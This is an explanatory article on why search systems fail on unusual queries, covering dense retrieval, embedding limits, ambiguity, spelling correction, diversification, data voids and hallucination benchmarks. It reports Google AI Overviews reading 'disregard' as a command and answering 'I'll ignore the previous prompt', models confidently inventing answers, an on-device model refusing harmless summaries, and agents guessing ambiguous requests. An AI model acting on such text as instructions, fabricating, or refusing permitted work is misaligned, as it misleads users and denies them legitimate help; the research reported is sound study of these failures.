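| BrowseComp-Plus | 4.1 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 |

BM25 comes last in every row. Qwen3 scored below it on only two of the 30 datasets. One was Touché-2020 again, and the other was a set of coding problems in Pony, a little-used programming language, where Qwen3 scored 1.0 and BM25 scored 7.9. Some of the progress may come from familiarity rather than better handling of new material. Seven of the nine systems, including all three instruction-trained models, had their best estimated scores on collections drawn from Wikipedia, which the researchers think is probably because of the amount of Wikipedia in training data.

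They then changed the queries of four datasets in five ways and measured what share of its score each dense model lost. The table gives the losses on MS MARCO for four of the changes.

| Change | Example of a changed query | Share of nDCG@10 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "who is the leader of the ontario pc paryt" | Instruction-trained models 6–12%, Contriever about 42% |
| Synonym | "when did the apple iphone se arriving out" | All models 22–27% |
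| Paraphrase | "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" | All models 13–20% |
| Small words removed | "donkey talk bible" | All models 3–10% |

The fifth change, swapping two words, lowered Contriever's performance on Natural Questions by only about 3%, but several of the larger models lost more.

Large models have made typing errors less of a problem, though not in every case. Two of the reasoning models, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, still lost about 27% of their scores on MS MARCO. Increasing a model's size also helps. On Natural Questions, typing errors lowered the score of the smallest Qwen3 model by 17.4% and that of the largest, which has about 13 times as many parameters, by 10.1%.

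The loss from synonyms is harder to interpret because a program chose the replacements, and some aren't correct English, such as "arriving out" for "come out". Some of the 22–27% loss must therefore come from garbled queries rather than from unfamiliar but correct words. Changing a word also affects short queries more, because each word makes up a larger share of the query. MS MARCO queries average six words, while HotpotQA queries average nearly 18, and the loss from paraphrasing on HotpotQA was only about 3%.

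Models whose document embeddings all point in similar directions tended to lose the most performance from synonyms and typing errors. Across seven retrievers on MS MARCO, this crowding had a correlation of 0.97 with the loss from synonyms. Crowding may help developers spot fragile models, but reducing it may not make them more stable, since a small retriever trained to push its document embeddings apart was no more stable than the ordinary version.

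Training for one kind of query can also damage performance on another. ReasonEmbed was the best model on nine of the 12 BRIGHT datasets, but its estimated score was only 0.2 on how-to questions, compared with 26.2 for BM25, and 0.8 on questions asking for advice, compared with 29.9. These are statistical estimates for a dataset of average difficulty, so they don't mean that ReasonEmbed found almost nothing. On Quora, a dataset of questions that people posted online, it actually scored 48.5, while BM25 scored 76.9 and every other dense model scored at least 81. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues suggest that ReasonEmbed's training didn't match these questions, though they couldn't confirm it. The other two reasoning models didn't have the problem.

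### Which dense models still lose to BM25

Only particular dense models now lose to BM25 outside their training data, though the belief that dense models lose in general remains common. Shah and colleagues still list failures on new domains and "lexical blind spots" among the weaknesses of embedding retrieval. In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) ran 33 retrievers, 25 of them dense, without tuning any of them to a dataset. On BEIR, where BM25 averaged 42.7, five dense models did worse, all of them designs from the early 2020s: SimCSE (24.4), DPR (25.1), SimLM (33.5), and ANCE and coCondenser (both 39.9). TAS-B tied with BM25, and the other 19 beat it, led by NV-Embed-v2 with 61.2.

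Results on LoTTE, a benchmark of rare and specialised questions from online forums, are more relevant to unusual queries. BM25 put a relevant document in its first five results for 47.7% of the questions. NV-Embed-v2 did so for 87.6% and even ANCE for 56.7%, but DPR for only 27.9%. A company that runs a model like DPR still has the old problem, but the newer models show that it isn't inherent in dense retrieval.

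BM25 was the fastest system in the comparison, averaging 28 milliseconds per query, and it needs no training data.

### What one embedding can't represent

The number of dimensions in an embedding also limits what retrieval can return, and training can't remove this limit. Suppose the earlier circle gains two documents, C at 190 degrees, opposite A, and D at 260, opposite B. If a query has a similarity of $s$ with A, it has $-s$ with C, so at least one of the two scores zero or less. Likewise, at least one of B and D scores zero or more. A and C therefore can't both rank above B and D, and no query can retrieve exactly that pair. Of the six possible pairs, only the four pairs of neighbours can be the top two. A third dimension would solve this, because four documents placed at the corners of a tetrahedron allow every pair.

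Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Suppose there are $n$ documents, and that for every possible set of $k$ of them some query scores all $k$ above all the others, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$. If the embeddings have length one and $d$ dimensions, then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

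The left side is the number of possible sets. Queries for two different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, because they must score some pair of documents in opposite orders, each by a clear margin. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, and comparing the volumes gives the formula.

With a gap of 0.2 in the scores, a collection of a million documents needs at least 52 dimensions to make every set of ten reachable, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. When Weller and colleagues ignored language and adjusted the numbers in the embeddings directly, they needed more than 18 dimensions to make every pair from 100 documents reachable, though the formula's minimum is four.

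The theorem doesn't show which sets are unreachable, and nearly all sets of 1,000 documents are random mixtures that nobody would want. To test whether retrieval fails on sensible queries, the researchers built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing about 50 things that one person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

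*Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) reports that the best of six dense retrievers with a single embedding per document put only 3.0% of the right documents in the top two results and 18.9% in the top 100. BM25 put 85.7% in the top two, and a model that keeps a separate embedding for each word or word piece put 23.1% there.

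The theorem does not appear to explain these scores. Direct adjustment can fit a smaller version of LIMIT, containing only the 46 people who are right answers, into 12 dimensions. Yet the best dense model, with thousands of dimensions available, put less than 60% of the right documents in the top two. Weller and colleagues themselves infer that the models have other weaknesses. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) notes that two other groups had found geometry not to be the main difficulty in LIMIT. It also reports that on realistic benchmarks dense retrievers often fall far short of what the positions of the documents would allow.

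*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which making the collection ten times larger adds only nine or ten dimensions for sets of ten. For most searches, the more pressing problem is probably that encoders don't learn to use the dimensions they have. LIMIT resembles a search for a passing detail in a long page, and a single embedding of the page may hold little information about any one detail. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, raising the share of right documents in its first ten results to no more than 2.8%.

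BM25's success on LIMIT is also fragile, because the queries repeat the exact words of the documents. When Weller's group replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, BM25 lost more than 89% of its score, while Qwen3's embedding model lost 38.9% and ended up with the higher score. Bracher and Vakulenko added documents that share words with the right ones but mean something different. This cut the share of right documents in BM25's top two results from 86% to 21%.

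### Queries that defeat most retrievers

If retrievers fail on different queries, a search engine can use one where another fails. Velev and Spitz tested this by comparing the 10% of queries on which each model did worst. On MS MARCO, the instruction-trained and general-purpose embedding models typically shared about two-thirds of their hardest queries with one another, so replacing one with another would not help with most of them. Retrievers from different families shared far fewer, so Velev and Spitz recommend combining families, for example a dense model with a lexical one. They didn't examine what the shared failures had in common.

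*OBLIQ-Bench* identifies a type of query on which nearly all retrieval systems fail, where the query describes a property that the documents show but never state. One task is to find tweets that take a certain attitude to a war without saying so, such as mocking people who treat distant fighting as entertainment. Another is to find the one passage among 213,650 that matches a vague recollection, without names or dates, of an exchange in a US congressional hearing.

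On the tweets, BM25 scored 0.2 in nDCG@10 and the best dense model, Gemini-Embedding-2, scored 13.5. LateOn, a small model with one embedding per word piece, often returned tweets that stated the attitude openly, which matched the topic but broke the condition. On the hearings, BM25 never returned the right passage in its first ten results, while Gemini-Embedding-2 did for 7.9% of queries and LateOn for 10.2%. All of these systems still returned ten passages for every query.

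The answers aren't hard to recognise. When Tchuindjo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, about 300 candidate passages for each query, including the right one, it ranked the right passage in the first ten for 95.7% of the hearing queries. Ranking these candidates was far easier than searching the whole collection, and the researchers had deliberately removed telltale words from the queries, so the gap between the two tasks is wider than it would be for ordinary searches. Still, the result shows that the failure occurs at the first stage of search, where the system compares the query with document embeddings computed in advance. A model that reads the query and a document together can notice irony or a half-remembered scene, but it is far too slow to read 213,650 passages for every search.

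Using GPT-5.2 to help with the search gave mixed results. When it worked as an agent, running four rounds of searches and reading the results of each, it raised the score on the tweets from 13.5 to 22.6 and found the right hearing passage for 18.5% of queries. But when it rewrote the query on a task that asked for other texts by the same writer, the score fell from 16.4 to 2.7. The researchers suspect that the rewriting kept the sample's topic but lost its style, which was the only useful clue.

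## How a system picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous query

When GPT-5.2 rewrote queries in *OBLIQ-Bench*, it probably kept their topic and lost their style. A system can also lose the topic if a query has two meanings and the system picks the wrong one. Suppose 80% of the people who type "hotels in georgia" on the travel site want the US state and 20% want the country. Both groups type the same words, so the text doesn't show which place a given person wants.

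Besides ambiguous names, Su and Cardie (2026) list questions that lack a date ("Who was the president?") and questions about works that exist in several versions ("Who played Annie?") in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They cite earlier research that found several plausible answers for over half of the questions in Natural Questions, the collection DPR learned from. Many ambiguous queries are therefore common, but some searchers have a rare meaning in mind, and several parts of a search engine favor more common meanings.

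Click records can bias a search system toward the more common meaning of an ambiguous query. If 80% of people who search a travel site for "hotels in georgia" want the US state and 20% want the country, hotels in Atlanta collect about four times as many clicks as hotels in Tbilisi and move up the page. Once the first page shows only Atlanta, people who want Tbilisi have nothing to click, so they search again for "hotels in tbilisi". The clicks logged for the original query then suggest that nearly everyone wants the state. The country's measured share falls below 20%, even though as many people want it as before.

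### Correcting a query that was already right

One query in ten contains a spelling mistake, according to Google, and *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (Kuznetsov, 2021) cites up to 20% for long-tail queries. A dictionary can't show which queries are mistakes, because new names appear every day. *Spelling correction as an iterative process* (Cucerzan and Brill, 2004) relies mainly on logs of past queries instead. In one log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times and "albert einstien" 525 times, so frequency is a decent guide to the correct spelling.

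A standard way to use frequency is to replace the typed string $w$ with the string $v$ that maximises

$$P(v)\,P(w \mid v)$$

Here $P(v)$ is how often people search for $v$, and $P(w \mid v)$ is the chance that someone who meant $v$ typed $w$. Suppose 100,000 people search for a popular name and one in 1,000 of them misspells it the same way, producing 100 searches for the misspelled string. If that string is also the correct name of something obscure, which ten people want, then 100 of the 110 people who typed it made a mistake. Correcting it is right 91% of the time but wrong for all ten people who wanted the obscure thing, and better estimates of the two probabilities wouldn't help them.

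Cucerzan and Brill's spelling corrector responded to the query "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6e" by suggesting "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6r", a more popular motorcycle. It suggested alternatives for 131 (15%) of the 864 test queries that two human annotators had accepted as valid. Using three or four months of query logs instead of two helped it fix more misspellings but also made it change more valid queries.

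The researchers weren't very worried about this, since a bad suggestion may do the searcher little harm. That reasoning doesn't hold when the engine searches for the changed query automatically. Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected*, an old column by Danny Sullivan, describes a man who disappeared from Yahoo's results because of an automatic spelling change. Yahoo's notice that it had searched for more than the typed words helped him work out why. Sullivan didn't object to automatic changes as long as the engine disclosed them.

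Names are especially likely to be wrongly corrected. The method in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) repeatedly changed rare names when it ran on Wikipedia articles. A search engine can hedge by searching for more than one version of the query. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes a speller that passes on several candidates, so that one bad early correction doesn't determine the results. But that speller learned which candidates to pass on from clicks, and most clicks come from people who wanted the common meaning.

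### Rewriting with a language model

Some search engines use a language model to expand a query before retrieval. The model may add related keywords, or it may write an imaginary answer that the engine uses to find similar documents. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) tested both methods and simple paraphrasing in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*.

On web searches with at least four recorded subtopics, adding keywords to the query raised BM25's nDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ranked, by 11.3 points. But the share of relevant pages that reached its first 100 results fell by 17.4 points, compared with 4.6 for less ambiguous searches. A test on names with at least four bearers suggests that the missing pages tend to be about less common meanings. Query expansion generally helped, or at least did no harm, in finding documents about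 the most popular bearers, but it helped less with obscure ones.

Gaps in the model's knowledge also hurt retrieval. On MS MARCO, imaginary answers raised BM25's score by 4.0 points when the model knew the real answer and lowered it by 1.1 points when it didn't. Imaginary answers often contain wrong names, and BM25 gives rare words such as names a lot of weight. Paraphrasing held up better, probably because it requires less knowledge of the subject.

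The models in these tests, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama, are several generations old. Current models have learned far more obscure facts and should invent fewer names. The bias towards popular meanings may last longer, because the popular meaning is more likely to be the intended one no matter how many facts a model has learned.

### Why ranking pages one by one fails

Ranking can still push pages about the country far down the results, even if the interpretation stage causes no problems and retrieval finds good pages about both Georgias. Assume that 80% of users want the state and 20% want the country, and that each page satisfies half of the users who want its Georgia and none of the others. A page about the state then has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of satisfying a random user, and a page about the country has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5). A ranker that sorts pages by this probability puts every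 page about the state above every page about the country.

If pages succeed or fail independently, ten pages about the state satisfy

$$0.8\,(1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 80\%$$

of users. Seven about the state and three about the country satisfy

$$0.8\,(1 - 0.5^{7}) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.5^{3}) \approx 97\%$$

The ranker scored every page correctly but did not account for the pages ranked above it. By the tenth position, nearly everyone who wants the state is already satisfied, so a tenth page about it raises the share of satisfied users by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas a first page about the country raises it by ten.

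Standard evaluation can hide the problem. If the people judging results for "Georgia" assume it means the state, ten good pages about the state get a perfect nDCG@10, and replacing one with a page about the country lowers the score.

*Diversification* algorithms choose pages for what they add to the list. One of them is IA-Select, which Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2009. It fills the list from the top, each time choosing the page $d$ with the largest gain:

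$$g(d) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid q)\,V(d,m) \prod_{d' \in S} \bigl(1 - V(d',m)\bigr)$$

$P(m \mid q)$ is the share of users who mean $m$ by the query $q$, $V(d,m)$ is the chance that page $d$ satisfies one of them, and $S$ is the set of pages already chosen. The product is the chance that a user who means $m$ is still unsatisfied. For the two Georgias, the first five choices go like this:

| Position | Gain from a page on the state | Gain from a page on the country | Choice |
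|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 10 points | State |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | State |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | Tie; say country |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | State |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie; say country |

The full list has six pages about the state and four about the country, and satisfies 97.5% of users, slightly more than the seven-three split. The chance of satisfaction falls only from 99.9% to 98.4% for people who want the state, and rises from zero to 94% for people who want the country.

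Under these assumptions, the tenth position should go to a meaning even if only one user in 500 has it in mind. But the algorithm has to estimate that share, often from click records, which undercount whatever the engine has stopped showing. The algorithm also can't choose a page that an earlier correction or rewrite of the query kept out of the candidates.

### "Disregard"

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews began to misidentify what kind of request a query was. On May 22, a user on X pointed out that searching for "disregard" no longer brought up a definition. The AI Overview instead read "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports that the same problem occurred with "ignore", "remember", "start", "finished" and "forget", and that adding the word "definition" didn't seem to help.

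MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reports that ordinary results, including Merriam-Webster's definition, still appeared below a large blank space. The fault was intermittent. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) describes a search that produced the usual definition once and failed the next time. Futurism typed "love me" and got "I love you! Consider me your go-to digital confidante."

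Google said the same afternoon that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would arrive soon. A spokesperson told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the large redesign of Search that Google had announced three days earlier, which many people had blamed.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the bug more fully on the AI Inside podcast on June 26, according to PPC Land's summary. Google had been extending definitions and explanations to many more words and languages, and the AI treated some of the new words as instructions. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said, adding that Google had found and fixed the bug.

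Mehta (2026) reported on June 15, in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, that a Reddit user had searched for "you mean a lot to me" to find out what the phrase implies, and the AI Overview replied "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried similar phrases and got a mixture of endearments and explanations. Generic phrases were more likely than specific idioms to produce an endearment. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that in October an AI Overview was still calling some queries a "message" that might be a typo.

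"Disregard" is an ordinary query for a dictionary, but as a complete message to a chatbot it is unusual and most likely an instruction. The model seems to have interpreted it as a chatbot message, although people who type a single word into a search box usually want to look it up. This explanation is partly a guess, because Google hasn't published the technical details, and one of Mehta's tests complicates it. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude answered the same affectionate phrases politely but without affection. Whatever keeps a chatbot's manner professional was apparently missing or weaker in the search product.

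A dictionary box can fail by lacking an entry, but it can't mistake a word for a command. A general model can define words, follow instructions and make conversation, so it can also fail by choosing the wrong task. Testing may easily miss such failures. Few dictionary words double as commands to a chatbot, so a random sample of new definitions might include none of them, and a tester who tried "disregard" once could have seen the correct result.

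### When to ask the user

A system can also ask which meaning the user has in mind. How much this helps depends on what the system would otherwise show. A diversified results page already satisfies 97.5% of the people searching for hotels in Georgia. Asking first and then showing only hotels in the right Georgia would raise that figure to 99.9%, which is too little to justify asking everyone. Asking helps more when a voice assistant gives a single answer, because guessing "the state" fails a fifth of the people who ask.

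Let $w$ be the cost of a wrong guess to the user, $c$ the cost of answering a question, and $p$ the share of users who want the likeliest meaning. Asking pays when

$$(1 - p)\,w > c$$

If $p$ is 80%, asking is better only when a wrong guess would inconvenience the user more than five times as much as the question. If answering takes five seconds and recovering from a wrong guess takes 20, the assistant should guess. If it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, it should ask.

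Language models usually answer an ambiguous question by guessing its meaning. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When told to answer the questions, even the models that produced the most clarifying questions did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved passages lowered that rate further, which is a problem for search products because they always add such passages. The result deserves somewhat less weight because the prompt told the models to answer and all ten were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

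*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests search agents on 210 questions, each describing an obscure thing using only features that it shares with a better-known one. The agent can search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, got 13.7% right, while the best score with all the missing details supplied was 71.5%. Scores without asking are low partly because the researchers revised any question that at least two of three models could answer without help. The more telling result is that forcing a model to ask before answering raised its accuracy from 14% to 40%.

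Overconfidence seems to explain only part of the gap, although Deng and colleagues blame it for all of it. Finding the right yes-or-no question is also hard, and even models that had to ask reached only 40%, far below 71.5%.

Newer agents also guess what ambiguous requests mean. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs. The agent had received a clarifying reply before choosing an item in only three of those successes. In 69, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, so it had guessed correctly. A test that checks only the final result gives full marks for a correct guess, and training on such a test would reward guessing.

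Asking users to clarify more often would also produce many unnecessary questions. In Su and Cardie's test, several models labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous when they had no retrieved passages. A model that asked about 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones would put about 400 useful questions to users and 255 pointless ones. Even the useful questions would delay some users unnecessarily. Asking which Georgia is meant, for example, delays the 80% who would have got the right answer anyway. A system can avoid this delay by answering for the most likely meaning and offering the other in a link, such as "Looking for the country of Georgia?" Most users can ignore the link, and the rest can reach the other meaning in one click.

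## Written answers when no good source exists

A search engine can interpret a query correctly and find the best page on the web for it, yet still give a bad answer because nobody has written a good page. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named such gaps in *Data Voids*. A *data void* is a search term for which relevant content is scarce, missing or deeply flawed.

Search engines have trouble with terms that a few poor pages mention. The problem doesn't arise for "basketball", which has more pages than anyone could read, or for a random string of letters, which returns an empty page that misleads nobody. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory pages that companies generate automatically for every town in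 the country. Hardly anyone had searched Bing for the name that month, so the engine also had few past searches to learn from.

Golebiewski and boyd mainly worried about propagandists who fill such gaps on purpose, but most voids cause problems without deliberate manipulation. They point out that deleting bad pages doesn't close a void, because more bad pages can take their place. Somebody has to write good ones. Until then, a ranking formula can work perfectly and still put a poor page first. A searcher looking at ten automatically generated links can at least see how little there is, but a fluent paragraph above the links makes this much harder to notice.

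### "How many rocks should I eat?"

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and within weeks people were sharing screenshots of strange answers. One was a response to the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google explained on its blog where that answer came from, in enough detail to follow the query through the stages of search.

The question is clearly worded, but it assumes that a person should eat some rocks. Practically nobody had asked Google this before the screenshots spread, so there was little record of which results satisfied people. There were also few pages to retrieve, since doctors have no reason to publish a recommended number of rocks. But a company that makes geological software had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its website, and that page matched the question closely. The company's site may also have looked like a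 respectable source on rocks, but Google hasn't said whether this affected the ranking. The language model then treated the satire as information and wrote an answer that linked to what Google called "one of the only websites that tackled the question".

This could happen even with every stage working as designed. To prevent it, the system needed a way to recognise a joke, or to treat a single odd page as too little evidence for an answer.

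Another AI Overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google blamed sarcastic posts on discussion forums, which it otherwise values for first-hand information. A data void is a poor explanation for this error, because the web has plenty of serious advice about pizza.

Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an AI Overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour as sources. It also used less user-generated content where that could mislead, and restricted AI Overviews for types of queries where they had been less helpful. Google said that many of the shared screenshots were fake, and that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That figure counts harmful or obscene material, so it can leave out answers that are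 quite wrong.

Two years later, long questions were still the searches most likely to get a written answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Among searches of six or more words, the rate was 58.1%. Unusual queries are often long questions, so many of them probably get an AI Overview unless Google's nonsense detection stops it. AI Overviews also still cited user-generated content. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites and together supplied nearly 13% of citations.

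### Bad sources and invented answers

A plausible falsehood from a language model is usually called a *hallucination*. In its 2024 explanation, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other products do, because it built them to show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer is consistent with this, since the linked page supported it and was the source of the error.

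A model can also write something that none of its sources contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, among other things, but none of the pages it cited said to do this. Checking each sentence against its citation would catch this error but not the advice to eat rocks, and a satire filter would catch only the advice to eat rocks.

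In April 2025, someone searched Google for the meaning of "You can't lick a badger twice", a saying that doesn't exist. The AI Overview gave the meaning as "you can't trick someone twice". Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports similar results for other phrases. "You can't golf without a fish" supposedly meant that you can't play without the right equipment, and the answer added that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape".

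The answer is a pretty good guess at what the badger phrase would mean if people used it, but it wrongly presents that guess as the meaning of an established saying. Google had announced better detection of nonsense a year earlier, but invented proverbs are hard for any detector to catch because real ones are often just as odd when taken literally. Most people typing these phrases were testing the system for fun. Someone who had misheard a real proverb could get an equally confident answer and would have less reason to doubt it.

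### Asking about things that don't exist

The question "When did the Battle for Wagner take place?" assumes that there was such a battle, whereas "Was there a Battle for Wagner?" allows the answer "no". In ordinary writing, people mostly ask for the dates of events that happened, and a date usually follows. Training a language model to continue such text therefore favors answering with a date, even when the model has learned nothing about the event.

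Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested this on a large scale with 62,411 concepts that don't exist. They made the names from parts of real ones:

- For technical terms, a program blended pieces of words and swapped the results into existing terms. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
- For events, places and creative works, it joined a common pattern to a more specific phrase from the same category, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner".

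The researchers then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents for each name, using four capitalization patterns, and threw out any that appeared. This can't prove that a name isn't used anywhere. A web search on part of the set flagged 4.6% of the names as real, but removing them didn't change the findings. Two people also rated samples for plausibility, and they found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones.

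The test covered 23 models, but only six small ones, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, went through the full set. Another language model judged the replies and counted any that didn't decline or question the concept as an invention. The six models invented answers 33.4% of the time when the question asked for a meaning, and 16.2% of the time when it asked whether the thing existed. Their overall rates differed widely, with Gemma 3 at 73.3% and Llama 3.1 at 7.3%.

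Newer models didn't reliably do better. The next table gives the percentage of invented answers on smaller samples. It includes the two newest models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Event, place or work: does it exist? | Event, place or work: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
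| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 10.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 |

Size didn't guarantee anything either. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version invented meanings for 50.9% of the terms, nearly twice the rate of the 8-billion version.

The false presumption can't be the whole explanation. A question about when a term originated also presumes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented an origin date for only 0.9% of terms, far below its rate on the plain existence question. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. The meaning of some invented terms can also be guessed from their words. "Levamisole dermatitis" joins the name of a real drug to a real skin condition, so a model that describes it as a skin reaction to the drug is making a reasonable guess, much like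 the badger answer. The test counts this as an invention, so its rates for meanings probably overstate the problem somewhat.

Even when models declined to answer, they sometimes made false statements about something related. The researchers found such statements in 17.2% of the 64 declined replies they read. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", the model Mistral 7B replied that the event wasn't widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it.

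Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that appeared no more than 15 times in the document collection, because people ask about rare diseases, minor festivals and obscure laws but seldom about things a program has assembled from word fragments. Across combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare real concepts, but at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. Models that readily describe invented concepts also tend to answer questions about obscure real ones. Those answers may be correct, though, and the correlation doesn't show how often they are.

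A search engine should have an advantage here because it can first look up what the user is asking about. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often decline to describe invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. This works only if the retrieval system can return an empty result, which dense retrieval can't do on its own. A search for a rare but real term may also return a few pages that barely mention it. The product that explained the idioms did so despite having access to Google Search.

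### A model with no search behind it

Some language models run entirely on a phone or laptop, often without a search tool to check their answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu audited the one that Apple offers to app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 ordinary questions that have answers.

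The model confidently invented an answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the rest. It refused one of the answerable questions (0.7%). Three other small models invented answers to the same false-premise questions less often: 26.4% for Gemma, 12.7% for Llama and 7.3% for Ministral.

The model's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. On a separate set of factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8% and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also trained a classifier to spot confident errors from 15 features visible to users, such as length and hedging words, but its AUROC was only 0.55. The model was cautious on another task, refusing to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts.

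These rates depend heavily on the questions. Gemma's 26.4% is for a 4-billion-parameter version. Jung and Gonen tested the same version on invented medical terms, and it made up answers 90.1% of the time. The methods also differ, because Pandey and colleagues counted an invention only when the stated confidence was at least 80 out of 100, and they identified refusals by matching phrases. A company that wants to know how often its own assistant will invent things has to test it on questions like those its users ask.

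### Why training produces guesses

In a widely discussed paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training makes false statements likely, and that the way the field scores models then discourages developers from removing them.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. The model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can still learn that a date comes after "was born on", but 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

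The general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $V$ are true and $E$ are false, and suppose the training text contains only true ones. Now set a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Use the language model as the judge, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If the judge's error rate is $\text{err}_{iiv}$ (for "is it valid"), the share of false statements in the model's own writing satisfies

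$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake by the judge.

1. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of them at least a fraction $a$ of the time.
2. Suppose it rejects true statements that make up a fraction $b$ of the training text. A model that imitates the text well gives roughly the same total probability to statements below the threshold, so about $b$ of its own writing falls there too. The true statements below the threshold can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$. The rest is false.
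3. The false output is therefore at least $a + b$, less $|V|/|E|$ and less $\delta$, which measures how far the model's total probability above the threshold differs from that of the training text. The judge's error rate is half of $a + b$, which gives the formula.

Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. $|V|/|E|$ is also small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays.

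As a rule of thumb, this means that a model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find many new ones, and similarly, when many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably never appeared. The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when they don't, as with many unusual queries.

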